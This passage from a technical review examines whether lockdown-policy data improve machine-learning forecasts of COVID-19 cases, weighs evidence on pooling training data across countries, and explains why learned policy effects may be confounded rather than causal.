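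All their models used past cases and seven other series: deaths, the reproduction number, tests, the share of tests that were positive, and three measures of vaccination. Each series was included at lags of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, for a total of 32 inputs. Adding the stringency index raised the total to 36, and adding its nine indicators instead raised it to 68.

The main model is the sum of two neural networks:

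$$\hat y_{i,t+h}=g(x_{it};\theta)+g(x_{it};\theta_i)$$

Here $x_{it}$ holds the inputs for country $i$ on day $t$. The parameters $\theta$ are the same for every country, while $\theta_i$ belong to country $i$ alone. The team first fitted the shared network to all seven countries, then fitted a second network for each country to the errors that remained. They compared four models:

- The pooled network uses only the shared part, so it is a global model for the G7.
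- The pooled network with country-specific terms uses both parts.
- The single-country network has the same design, but the team trained it separately on each country.
- The linear model, a panel vector autoregression, lets each country's cases depend on the recent data of all seven but allows only straight-line relationships.

The team tested its forecasts recursively. It trained on data up to 30 January 2021, made forecasts, then added a week of data, retrained and forecast again, repeating this until December 2022. Each forecast used only earlier data, including earlier policy data.

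The table gives the RMSE without policy inputs, averaged here over the seven countries. Because the team rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.092 is presumably about 9% of the gap between a country's lowest and highest case rates.

| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Pooled, with country-specific terms | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
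| Single-country network | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.308 |
| Linear model | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

The pooled network had the lowest error in every country at every horizon. Adding country-specific terms made the forecasts worse in all 21 comparisons and raised the average error at 7 days by 40%. Evidently, either the data from seven countries were not enough to estimate each country's differences accurately, or those differences changed too quickly to be useful.

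The pooled network's error was 72% below the single-country network's at 7 days, but that gap probably overstates the value of pooling, because the single-country networks may have been worse than a constant forecast. Their RMSE was 0.33. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an RMSE of 0.29 on a series spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a constant forecast does better still on case curves, which spend most of their time near the bottom of their range. The single-country networks' average error also fell as the horizon grew, which suggests that they made little use of recent cases. They probably learned little, since they had up to 15 layers to fit and only about 300 rows in the first training period. Chronopoulos and colleagues didn't include a no-change forecast, so the table doesn't show how good the pooled network was in absolute terms.

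### One index against nine indicators

To measure the value of policy data, the team divided each model's RMSE with policy inputs by its RMSE without them. A ratio of 0.85 means policy data cut the error by 15%, and a ratio above 1 means they made the forecast worse. Here are the ratios for the pooled network. A dagger marks a difference significant at the 10% level or better.

| Country | Index, 7 days | Index, 14 days | Index, 21 days | Nine indicators, 7 days | Nine indicators, 14 days | Nine indicators, 21 days |
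|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| France | 0.93 | 0.91† | 0.88† | 0.83† | 0.89 | 0.88† |
| Germany | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.86† | 0.85† | 0.87† | 0.85† |
| Italy | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.84† | 0.83† |
| Japan | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86† | 0.85† | 0.86† | 0.84† |
| UK | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84† | 0.89† | 0.93 |
| US | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 0.85† | 0.91† | 0.89† |

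The stringency index worsened the 7-day forecasts in five of the seven countries. The nine separate indicators improved the 7-day forecasts in all seven, by 6% to 17%, and also improved every forecast at 14 and 21 days. The index became more useful at longer horizons, as expected if measures take time to work, but the average gain from the nine indicators stayed at 12% to 14% at all three horizons.

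The daggers come from the Diebold–Mariano test. For each day, it takes the squared error of the forecast without policy minus the squared error of the forecast with policy. If $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, the test statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{se}(\bar d)}$$

where the standard error $\mathrm{se}(\bar d)$ measures how uncertain the average is. A statistic far from zero would be unlikely if the two forecasts were equally accurate. Significance depends on how consistent the difference is as well as on its size. Italy's 7-day ratio with nine indicators is almost the same as Japan's, but only Japan's is significant. The 32% increase in error that the index caused in the United States isn't significant either, probably because it came from a few bad weeks. Two years of data contain only a handful of waves, and forecasts differ most during waves.

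Results for the other models were mixed. Adding the nine policy indicators worsened the single-country network's 7-day forecasts in four of the seven countries, plausibly because it had to learn from 68 inputs and a few hundred rows. The indicators improved the linear model's 7-day forecasts in all seven countries, but its errors remained much larger than those of the pooled network without policy data.

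Chronopoulos and colleagues blame the stringency index's weights, which Oxford's researchers chose, and conclude that forecasters should estimate them from data. That agrees with the earlier evidence that an average hides which policies a country chose. But penalizing large network weights, a standard protection against overfitting, raised the 7-day error of their pooled network with nine indicators by between 37% and 85%, depending on the country. This routine training choice changed the error several times as much as the policy data did. The paper reports one figure per model, without the variation between training runs, so some of the ratios near 1 may be noise.

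In the paper's appendix, policy data cut the 7-day forecast error of the pooled network with nine indicators by an average of 9% up to April 2022 and by 23% from May to December 2022. The later gain was larger in every country except Canada. The main text describes the opposite pattern, with gains often stronger in the earlier part of the test, when infections were high. The larger later gain is also odd because most of these governments had lifted most of their restrictions by May 2022, so there were few policy changes for a model to use.

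One possible explanation is that the network used the policy levels to identify the stage of the pandemic. Low levels of every measure are typical of the period when most people had some immunity and fewer took tests, so the network could have recognised that period and adjusted its forecasts. This is only a guess, because the vaccination series could have served the same purpose. If it is right, the lower error is weak evidence about what policies do.

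If the lags count back from the day of the forecast, as the formula implies, the newest case count and policy level the network receives are both a week old. It then misses the latest measures, which are the most likely to add information to the case data. It also misses the latest cases, and policy data may have partly made up for them, so a model with up-to-date counts might gain less from policy data.

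### What the pooled network learned about policy

Chronopoulos and colleagues also looked inside the network by calculating partial derivatives:

$$d_{ijt}=\frac{\partial\, g(X_t;\hat\theta)}{\partial x_{ij,t-h}}$$

This is the change in the predicted case rate per unit change in input $j$ for country $i$, $h$ days earlier, with all other inputs fixed. A negative value means stricter policy lowers the forecast. They calculated it for every day and smoothed the results over 60 days.

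The stringency index had a more negative effect at lags beyond 7 days. The effect was strongest in late 2021 and early 2022, when the Omicron variant spread, except in Japan, where it was strongest in late summer 2022. Policy appeared less effective in Italy than elsewhere. The team also reports much weaker effects in the second half of the sample and attributes this to vaccination, which is hard to reconcile with a peak during Omicron.

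The separate indicators gave less consistent results. School closures lowered forecast cases more as the lag grew from 7 to 28 days, most of all in Italy. But in the UK, the network associated school closures early in the pandemic with more cases. Closing schools is unlikely to spread the virus, so this association must reflect something else. Workplace closures lowered forecast cases at short lags, particularly in Germany and the UK, but their effects at longer lags varied in sign.

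The derivatives have no confidence bands because the team knew of no rigorous way to compute them for this kind of model. The team also warns against reading too much into the derivatives, since the measures are highly correlated with one another.

### Other tests with past policy only

Other studies are often harder to interpret because they lack a version of the model without policy inputs. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Growth in Confirmed COVID-19 Infection Cases* (Yeung, Roewer-Despres and colleagues, 2021) used data from April to September 2020 to predict 14-day growth in cumulative cases for each of 114 countries. Its five standard methods took as inputs the current growth rate, the case total, OxCGRT data and six scores for national culture.

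They measured how informative each input was with mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent and rises as they become more closely related. Current growth scored 0.87 and the stringency index 0.64, but school closing scored only 0.18 and contact tracing 0.03. All six culture measures had higher scores than every individual policy measure. Since a culture measure never changes within a country, it can't help predict when growth will speed up or slow down. It can only distinguish countries from one another, which may also explain part of the stringency index's high score. Mutual information was also calculated separately for each input, so it can't show whether the index adds anything to current growth.

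Yeung and colleagues tested their models in three ways, and the choice of test made an enormous difference:

| How they divided the data | Lowest MAE | Variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Random days for testing | 0.031 | 0.96 |
| Later days for testing | 0.089 | 0.51 |
| Unseen countries for testing | 0.167 | 0.57 |

A growth of 1 means that the total doubled, so an error of 0.167 is about 17 percentage points. The random division makes the models look more accurate than they would be in real use, because the 14-day growth figures for 20 June and 21 June share 13 days, and one can be in the training data while the other is in the test data. A forecaster working in real time has no data from later days. Growth was also much slower in the later days, which makes the middle row look better than it should. These errors don't show how much the policy inputs contributed, because there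 is no run that leaves those inputs out.

Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues (2021) ran such a comparison in *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, but with mobility data instead of policy data. They trained an LSTM on 531 US counties to forecast total new cases over the next two weeks, and measured mobility by the number of requests for driving directions in Apple Maps. Lockdowns work mainly by reducing movement and contact, so an up-to-date measure of movement should be at least as useful for forecasting as the rules.

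On data from before August 2020, adding mobility raised the correlation between forecast and actual totals from 0.69 to 0.79 in held-out validation counties. From August 2020 to January 2021, the correlation was 0.83 with mobility and 0.82 without it, and the mean absolute error was 605 cases with mobility and 597 without. Hssayeni and colleagues suggest that movement mattered less once people wore masks and knew how to avoid infection. The relationship learned in the first wave may not have held later.

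An undergraduate thesis at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, *Development of an early warning system for emerging pandemics* (Samper Argelagués, 2025), also provides some minor evidence. It trained recurrent networks on weekly cases and OxCGRT indices from 44 countries, and they forecast the next week's cases in unseen countries with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. Setting every policy input for Latvia to zero barely changed the forecast, except that it underestimated one peak. A network given only past cases did very well, while several versions given only policy data did badly.

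This fits the objection that recent case counts make policy data redundant, at least for forecasts one week ahead. But the zeroing exercise covers only one country, and some of the thesis's error figures can't be right, because the MAE is larger than the RMSE for the same forecasts.

Elsewhere the gains vary from negligible to implausibly large. Adding a simple on/off lockdown record to ALeRT-COVID cut the error of its 7-day forecasts by 22%, while in the Qatar ablations the reduction ranged from 2% to 86%.

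### Systems from 2024 to 2026

Forecasters in the United States seem to have relied little on policy data. According to *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, research groups usually train COVID-19 forecasting models on past cases or hospitalisations, along with contextual data such as mobility. Newer systems built on large language models can use a wider range of information because they can process text.

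The best-known example of a forecasting model with policy inputs is PandemicLLM, which Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*. It predicts whether a US state's COVID-19 hospitalisation rate will fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially over the next one or three weeks. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on prompts of about 300 words describing the state's population, health system, vaccination, policies and circulating variants. A small recurrent network converts recent hospitalisation figures into a form the language model can use.

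Du and colleagues turned OxCGRT codes into sentences instead of the usual numbers. For example, they might write in a prompt that a state had moved from recommending school closures to having no restrictions, while its rules on gatherings hadn't changed. This wording separates a change in policy from its level and doesn't force the steps between levels to be equal.

The test covered all 50 states over 16 weeks from September 2022. It compared the system with four models that had neither policy nor variant data, and with PrevTrend, a simple baseline that assumes the latest mix of trends across the states will continue.

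| Model | Correct category, 1 week | Correct category, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, 70 billion parameters | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| PandemicLLM, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 45.4% |
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 34.3% |
| Best of the four other models | 46.8% | 37.8% |

The language models were clearly more accurate, but this doesn't show that policy text helped, because they also differed from the other models in design, training and several kinds of data. The 2024 preprint includes no ablation in which the models were retrained without the policy text, though this would have been easy. The period is also poorly suited to such a test, because few states still had restrictions in late 2022.

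Du and colleagues did test two other parts of the system. Removing the network that reads the hospitalisation series cut the smallest model's accuracy one week ahead from 55.4% to 44.6%, so the model needed the series to beat PrevTrend. In the other test, adding information about BQ.1, a variant that the World Health Organization described in late October 2022 and that was dominant by December, reduced the 13-billion-parameter model's error three weeks ahead by 28%, on a measure that penalises confident forecasts far from the truth.

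The variant result is encouraging for policy inputs. A description of a new variant improved the forecasts without retraining, and a new variant, like a new lockdown, changes the trend before the change is obvious in hospital figures. Whether a description of a new lockdown would also improve this system's forecasts is untested. The journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), again presents the ability to use complex, non-numerical information as the main advantage.

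Other new systems leave policy out. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models on monthly reports of cases and deaths, including Chinese surveillance data from January 2009 to February 2025. Most diseases have no equivalent of OxCGRT, so a forecaster who wanted to add policy would first have to compile the policy data.

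### When the model receives the policies later adopted

In all the tests described so far, the model received only the policy data available up to the day of the forecast. Wang and colleagues' US model instead received policy and mobility data for the following 35 days. Adding some policies to the mobility data cut its average error by 29% in their first study and by 53% in their second, far more than in the G7 test.

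Part of the advantage is legitimate, but part comes from leaked information about future cases. Suppose cases are flat on 1 October and the model receives a schedule with a lockdown from 20 October. Governments usually impose lockdowns when cases are high, so the schedule is evidence that cases are about to surge. A network that reads the whole schedule at once can raise its forecast for mid-October, before the lockdown begins. A network that processes the schedule one day at a time can use this evidence from 20 October. In both cases, the error falls even if the lockdown has no effect on infections.

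Knowing future policies doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Zehtabian and colleagues' global models received them and still forecast poorly over several months. In Samper Argelagués's thesis, a network that received future policy levels explained only 60% of the variance. But it also had to predict several weeks at once, and the version that trained best had just three units in each hidden layer, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the policy data.

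A forecaster working in real time doesn't know which policies will be in force during the weeks being forecast. The simplest approach is to assume that current measures will continue, which is reasonable for a week or two but wrong whenever a government reacts to the surge that the model predicts. The alternative is to predict what the government will do, as SIMLR does with probabilities set by hand. A model could instead learn these probabilities from the behavior of many governments, but they might be wrong for any one of them.

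The remaining option is to make a separate forecast for each policy path, such as keeping schools open or closing them next Monday, instead of a single forecast. *EpiWorld* (2026) takes this approach because policies change the data that a forecaster later observes. A language model proposes measures based on public health guidance, and a learned model of the epidemic responds to them. The language model can test a proposal's predicted effects before recommending it.

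Forecasting cases under several possible policy paths removes the need to guess what the government will do, but the model must learn the effect of policy much more accurately. A model can ignore its policy inputs and still forecast accurately one week ahead, as the Barcelona networks did. If it ignores them when comparing policy paths, it predicts the same number of cases for every path, and the comparison is useless.

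## Does it matter which countries a model is trained on?

Policy records can also help a forecaster choose the training countries. The Qatar study grouped countries this way, but it did not compare its clusters with other groups of the same size. In the G7 test, one pooled network easily beat networks trained on single countries. This suggests that adding data from other countries helps, but it doesn't show which countries to choose.

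### More data or more relevant data

Suppose a forecaster wants one number for a country, such as the percentage by which closing schools cuts transmission. The country's own data give an estimate whose error has variance $s$. The true value also differs from country to country, with variance $t$. If the forecaster instead uses the average of the estimates from $k$ other countries, the expected squared error is

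$$E = t+\frac{t}{k}+\frac{s}{k}$$

The first $t$ is there because the target country may itself be unusual, and no number of other countries can remove it. The term $t/k$ allows for the chance that the $k$ countries are an unusual set, and $s/k$ is the noise left after averaging their estimates. Here are some values with $s=1$:

| Source of the estimate | $t$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own data | – | 1.00 |
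| Sixteen other countries | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Four somewhat more similar countries | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Four much more similar countries | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Choosing four countries that differ 20% less makes the estimate worse, because the noise term rises from 0.06 to 0.25. The estimate breaks even only if the variance between the chosen countries falls by three quarters, from 0.25 to 0.0625. Economists who forecast many series at once call this a trade-off between estimation uncertainty and parameter heterogeneity, as in the subtitle of *Forecasting with panel data* (2024).

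The advantage of using more countries shrinks as data accumulate. If $s$ falls to 0.1, the sixteen countries and the four somewhat more similar ones both give an error of about 0.27, but the target country's own data then give an error of only 0.1. Choosing fewer countries for a modest gain in similarity therefore makes forecasts worse early in an epidemic, when a forecaster most needs data from other countries, and hardly matters later. Early on it is also hard to tell which countries are similar, because their policy records are short too.

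Countries' errors aren't independent, though, which favours selection. A new variant can reach many countries in the same weeks and distort all their estimates in the same direction. If any two countries' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging sixteen countries reduces the noise only to 0.25, not 0.06. The four similar countries then break even at $t=0.09$, which is still a large reduction.

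### Why one model can fit countries that differ

A forecasting model uses each country's recent cases as input, so it can predict growth after one history and decline after another instead of simply averaging its training countries. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) used this fact to argue that a global model doesn't need its series to be similar.

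Their proof starts with a forecaster who fits a separate model to each of 40 countries and gets 40 forecasts. If the 40 case histories all differ, a single function can map each history to the forecast its separate model made. If two histories are identical, their models are identical too, and so are their forecasts, because the same procedure fitted both models to the same data. A single function can therefore always match the separate models' forecasts.

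The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this function, and it assumes that the function takes the whole history as input. A network with a 21-day window can't distinguish two countries whose last 21 days are the same, even if one had a large wave three months earlier and now has far more immunity. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore recommend longer windows for global models than for models of a single series.

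The guarantee also fails when a model predicts a series only from other series. Their example is a global model that predicts both ice cream and umbrella sales from temperature alone. A global model that received only policy levels would have the same problem, because it would give the same forecast to every country with the same levels. The networks in the XPRIZE contest behaved much like this once their case windows contained only their own predictions.

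The second part of the argument concerns overfitting. Suppose a forecaster divides $K$ series into $P$ groups of equal size and picks a model for each group from $H$ candidates. Each series has $N$ effectively independent observations, which is fewer than its number of days. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{P\ln H+\ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

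A global model has $P=1$ group, and single-country training has $P=K$ groups. The total amount of data, $NK$, is the same for any grouping, but with more groups the forecaster must choose more models, which leaves more room to fit noise.

With 40 countries, 100 effective observations each, 1,000 candidate models and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.036 for one global model, 0.095 for ten groups and 0.187 for 40 separate models. By this measure, ten groups are better than one global model only if they lower the training error by more than 0.059. The bound describes a worst case, so its figures aren't predictions. It also assumes that the series are independent and that the forecaster fixed the groups before looking at the data. Epidemics in neighbouring countries aren't independent, and grouping countries by their case curves breaks the second assumption and adds to the risk of overfitting.

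### Evidence from other kinds of forecasting

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas on sales, electricity demand, tourism and many other series. One dataset covered COVID-19 deaths in 56 regions over 90 days from 22 January 2020. On this dataset and most of the others, a single linear model with a long enough window of past values gave more accurate forecasts than standard methods fitted to each series separately.

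The result on random clustering mentioned earlier comes from the same tests. Several datasets were each divided at random into ten equal groups, and a linear model was fitted to each group. The ten models usually beat a single linear model fitted to all the series, which was too simple for so many.

Grouping series by a real difference, how often they were recorded, also helped. The M4 forecasting competition included 100,000 series from many fields, recorded at intervals from an hour to a year. Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared one model for all the series with a separate model for each interval. They measured error relative to a simple benchmark forecast, so lower is better.

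| Model | One for all series | One per group | One for all, with descriptions as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.928 | 0.856 | – |
| Deep network | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.760 |

Separate models had lower error than a single model trained on all the series indiscriminately, by 8% for the linear version and 6% for the network. The most relevant result for lockdown policies is that a single network did as well as the separate networks when it received the recording interval and some statistics about each series as extra inputs. In an epidemic model, the policy record is such an input, so a network that has it may not need the countries sorted by policy first.

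*Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives some support for training on clusters of similar series. Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl described each series by 18 features, such as the strength of its trend and of its seasonal pattern, let a clustering algorithm choose the number of groups, and trained one LSTM per group. They compared these with a single LSTM trained on all the series, measuring error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the true value.

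On daily cash withdrawals from 111 British cash machines, the clustered LSTMs had an error of 21.7% and the single LSTM 23.5%, a highly significant difference (p = 0.0007). On 72 monthly series, most of them artificial, the errors were 10.5% and 10.7%, and the differences between the LSTM versions were not significant (p = 0.80).

When Bandara and colleagues averaged over several forecast start dates instead of one, the gain from clustering shrank from 8% to 2% on the cash-machine series, although it grew on the monthly series. Exponential smoothing, an old method that forecasts each series separately, beat both LSTMs on the cash machines. The study also didn't test random clusters, so the gain could come solely from the extra flexibility of fitting a separate model to each cluster.

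### Cyprus and 45 other European countries

Komodromos and colleagues ran the closest epidemic test. They forecast cases in Cyprus for the next seven days from the previous 14. They used daily case counts for 46 European countries from OxCGRT, but replaced the Cypriot series with more consistent figures from the country's health ministry.

They used a transformer and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They gave both models the logarithms of the counts and also rescaled the transformer's inputs for each country, so that large countries would not dominate the training.

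The team trained each model on four sets of countries: Cyprus alone, the countries whose epidemics correlated with the Cypriot one, those whose epidemics didn't, and all the countries together. To measure correlation, they ranked the days in each country from fewest to most cases and calculated how closely each ranking agreed with the Cypriot one. The cut-off for counting as correlated was 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement.

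Between October 2020 and June 2022, 26 countries were above this cut-off and 19 were below. Greece was the closest to Cyprus, at 0.68, followed by Denmark and Iceland. Sweden, Poland and Albania were among those below. The team formed the actual groups from the training period, so their membership may have differed slightly.

The first test period lasted 182 days. It included the second half of Cyprus's largest wave, which ran from December 2021 to April 2022, and its last wave, in the summer. The table gives the MAPE averaged over the seven days, with the standard deviation across 15 training runs in brackets.

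| Training countries | XGBoost | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus only | 27.4% (0.5) | 32.4% (7.8) |
| Correlated | 24.4% (0.5) | 26.5% (9.0) |
| Uncorrelated | 25.1% (0.3) | 23.5% (2.6) |
| All | 24.5% (0.3) | 24.1% (3.8) |

Training on any set of foreign countries reduced the error, and the choice of set made little difference. XGBoost's error was 0.7 percentage points lower with the correlated countries, while the transformer's was 3 points lower with the uncorrelated ones. The transformer's errors varied so much from run to run that its gap could easily be chance. The XGBoost gap is probably real for this test period, but the standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training, so they don't show whether the sets would rank the same way in other months or for another country.

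With 19 or 26 countries in a group, the noise term in the formula above is already small, so a difference between the two groups would mostly reflect how much their members differ from Cyprus. The near-tie suggests that correlated curves are a poor guide to that difference. Increasing the number of countries from about 20 to 45 should also help little, and the models trained on all countries were no better than those trained on the better half.

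One result does favour training on similar countries. Measured in cases instead of percentages, XGBoost's average error was 17% lower with the correlated countries than with the uncorrelated ones (352 against 423 cases a day). The difference came from the wave days, when cases were high and forecasts matter most. The transformer again did better with the uncorrelated countries (372 against 408), though with a large spread.

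Komodromos and colleagues suggest that a single correlation misses much of what countries have in common. A country that had the same wave as Cyprus a month earlier could count as uncorrelated, because the day-by-day rankings would disagree. Yet the argument for learning from places further ahead relies on such countries.

For the other two periods, the team compared only two training sets, Cyprus alone and all countries. The second period had no waves, and the third came from the last part of the data.

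| Test period | Model | Cyprus only | All countries | Average of last seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | XGBoost | 25.3% | 19.2% | 22.1% |
| Second | Transformer | 28.7% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Third | XGBoost | 25.1% | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| Third | Transformer | 30.5% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

The last column shows a forecast that repeats the average of the past week. Both models were less accurate than this forecast when trained on Cyprus alone and more accurate when trained on all countries. This is better evidence for pooling than in most studies, because the comparison includes a simple forecast as well as a weak single-country network.

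### When extra regions hurt

The Cypriot data also contain cases where foreign data made things worse. With seven days of input instead of 14, XGBoost's error was 28.3% after training on all countries and 27.5% after training on Cyprus alone. A week of cases may be too little to show what kind of epidemic the model is looking at, which would fit Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument that global models need longer windows. (The pooled model's daily forecasts did miss by fewer cases on average, 406 against 431, but its forecasts of the seven-day total were worse both in cases and as a percentage.)

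On the 75 days outside waves in the first test period, XGBoost's error was lower when it was trained on Cyprus alone (25.0%) than on all countries (25.9%) or the correlated ones (26.3%). The absence of a wave can't by itself explain this, because foreign data cut the error by a quarter in the second period, which had no waves. The losses from adding foreign data were also about one percentage point, much smaller than the gains elsewhere. Qian and colleagues found larger losses in April 2020, when adding data from the rest of the world made forecasts for India, Russia and Egypt worse.

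In another group of models, the network learns how much each region should draw on the others. *EARTH* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a map of neighbouring regions and links each region to the few others with the most similar past case curves. It compares the curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches and shifts them before measuring the distance between them. Two regions that had the same wave a month apart count as similar, unlike in the Cypriot study.

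From this starting point the network learns a weight $e_{vu}(t)$ for the influence of region $u$ on region $v$ at time $t$. The weights can change as the epidemic develops and needn't be the same in both directions. New infections in region $v$ then depend on the infections elsewhere through the sum

$$\sum_u e_{vu}(t)\,I_u(t)$$

where $I_u$ stands for infection in region $u$. (In the network it is a list of learned numbers, not a count of people.)

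To test whether learning these weights improved accuracy, Wan and colleagues removed parts of the network and compared the RMSE of forecasts five and ten steps ahead for COVID-19 in Australian regions and flu-like illness in US regions.

| Links between regions | Australia, 5 | Australia, 10 | US, 5 | US, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and changing over time | 156.8 | 177.6 | 1,080 | 1,244 |
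| Every region linked to every other | 192.1 | 194.7 | 1,192 | 1,347 |
| No learned changes over time | 227.6 | 290.0 | 1,184 | 1,302 |

Using every possible link raised the error by 8% to 23%. Wan and colleagues attribute this to redundant information, and found that extra links did more harm in Australia, which has few regions, than across the US states. However, in Australia the network without time-varying links did worse than the one with every link, so a poor selection of links can produce larger errors than using them all.

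EARTH learns the weights that turn current infections into new ones from all regions together and uses the same weights for every region, so it is not evidence for training on selected countries. The links between regions determine whose current infections enter a region's forecast. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's terms, EARTH is a global model of regions that influence one another. Wan and colleagues mention lockdowns as a reason for the links to change over time, but the network has no policy inputs and has to infer such changes from the case data.

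*Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics* (2025) describes a model that shares information across populations without selecting which ones to borrow from. "Exchangeable" means that, before seeing the data, the model treats all populations as equally alike, whether countries, islands or age groups. Each population still gets its own curve over time. Qian and colleagues' Gaussian process instead assumes in advance that countries with similar features and policies have similar parameters. Komodromos and colleagues also cite a "doubly multi-task" Gaussian process from 2025, which predicts cases and deaths by combining information specific to each series with information shared between them.

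A forecasting model can also borrow data from other diseases. *Dynamic spatiotemporal graph attention networks for cross-regional multi-disease forecasting and intervention optimization* describes a network that learns jointly from flu-like illness, dengue, respiratory syncytial virus and hand, foot and mouth disease, on the grounds that weather, travel and NPIs affect them all. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had already suggested training a pandemic model on outbreaks from other decades or of other pathogens. If training across diseases works, requiring the training countries to have had the same lockdown policy looks far too strict.

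### A test of policy similarity

Komodromos and colleagues judged similarity by case curves and left policy data to future work. Matching countries by their epidemics helped little, which is discouraging if countries with similar policies are useful for training because their epidemics look alike. But such countries might instead be useful because their people respond alike to the same rules, which the Cypriot study did not test.

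Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would separate these possibilities, though the data are public. The design extends the random-group control proposed for Qatar:

1. Choose about 40 target countries and ten forecast dates between late 2020 and 2022, so that the tests include rising, falling and quiet periods.
2. On each date, compare the target's record on the nine separate policy indicators with every other country's, using only data up to that date and no case counts. Take the 16 closest countries.
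3. Train the same model on the target's own data plus one of several sets: these 16 countries, 100 random groups of 16, the 16 countries with the most similar case curves, all countries, or none.
4. Forecast 7, 14 and 21 days ahead, and compare each error with that of a no-change forecast.

The main result would be the share of the 100 random groups that the policy group beats. If policy similarity is irrelevant, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The average over 40 independent targets would then have a standard error of $0.29/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.046, so an average above about 0.59 would be hard to explain by chance. But the same waves hit many of the targets at once, so they are not independent. A more careful analysis would calculate one average per forecast date and check whether it stays above 0.5 across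 dates.

A model trained on the policy group could forecast better than nearly all the models trained on random groups and still do worse than the model trained on all countries. Training on countries with similar policies would then help, but too little to make up for the discarded data, as with the four somewhat more similar countries in the first example. If the policy group did no better than the group with similar case curves, a forecaster could skip the policy records and choose countries by their case curves.

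Governments often copied their neighbours, and rich countries could afford different measures from poor ones, so grouping countries by policy may amount to grouping them by region or income. A second set of random groups with the same mix of regions and incomes as the policy group would control for this. Researchers should also choose the group size and the measure of policy distance using data from before the test period, because someone who tries twenty measures on the test data will probably find one that seems to work.

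The experiment should test each model with and without policy inputs. The M4 result suggests that grouping might help only the models without policy inputs. With five training runs for each of the 104 training sets, the experiment takes 416,000 runs. If XGBoost needs ten seconds per run, that is 48 days on one machine, or two days on 24 machines.

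## Why a learned policy effect may not be a causal one

That experiment would rank training sets by forecast error, as nearly every study so far does. But a minister deciding whether to reopen schools needs to know how many extra cases reopening would cause. A model can forecast accurately and still get the size or even the direction of that effect wrong.

### How an input can help a forecast and mislead about policy

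Suppose that without a lockdown, cases in an outbreak grow by either 0.05 or 0.25 a day (5% or 25%), and the two are equally likely. A lockdown cuts daily growth by 0.10. Governments lock down in 20% of the slow outbreaks and 80% of the fast ones. Out of 100 outbreaks, this gives:

| Underlying growth | Lockdown | Outbreaks | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | 40 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | yes | 10 | −0.05 |
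| 0.25 | no | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | yes | 40 | 0.15 |

Average growth is 0.11 in the 50 outbreaks with a lockdown and 0.09 in the 50 without. A model whose only input is the lockdown therefore learns an effect of +0.02 on growth, although a lockdown lowers growth by 0.10. The learned effect is confounded because the underlying growth rate influences both the government's decision to lock down and the case count.

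The lockdown input still improves the forecast. Without it, the model can at best predict the overall average of 0.10 every time, with a mean squared error of 0.0065. With it, the model predicts 0.11 or 0.09, and the error falls to 0.0064. An ablation would rightly favour keeping the input, because a lockdown is a sign of a fast outbreak. But the gain lasts only while governments keep reacting to outbreaks in the same way. If they began to lock down in a random half of outbreaks, the same model's error would be 0.0136, compared with 0.0125 for a model that ignored lockdowns.

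A model given the underlying growth rate would estimate the lockdown effect correctly. In slow outbreaks, growth is −0.05 with a lockdown and 0.05 without one. In fast outbreaks, it is 0.15 with a lockdown and 0.25 without one. The difference is −0.10 in both cases. Forecasting models don't observe the underlying rate, but it can be partly inferred from recent case counts. The next table shows what a model learns if recent cases indicate the correct rate only some of the time, while governments know the true rate.

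| Recent cases point to the right rate | Learned effect of lockdown | Squared error without lockdown input | Squared error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | +0.020 | 0.0065 | 0.0064 |
| 80% | −0.012 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| 90% | −0.044 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| 95% | −0.068 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 |
| 100% | −0.100 | 0.0016 | 0 |

In the 95% row, the lockdown input cuts the squared error by about a third, yet the learned effect is still about a third too small. The two-branch network prevents stricter measures from raising the forecast. That restriction would change the +0.02 in the first row to zero, which is closer to the true effect but still implies that lockdowns do nothing.

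The table assumes that governments know more about an outbreak than the model does. They often do, because ministers hear from hospitals and scientific advisers before case counts change. If governments reacted only to the counts that the model also receives, a model that used those counts correctly would avoid the problem, because among outbreaks with identical counts, the decision to lock down would be unrelated to underlying growth.

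### Evidence that governments reacted

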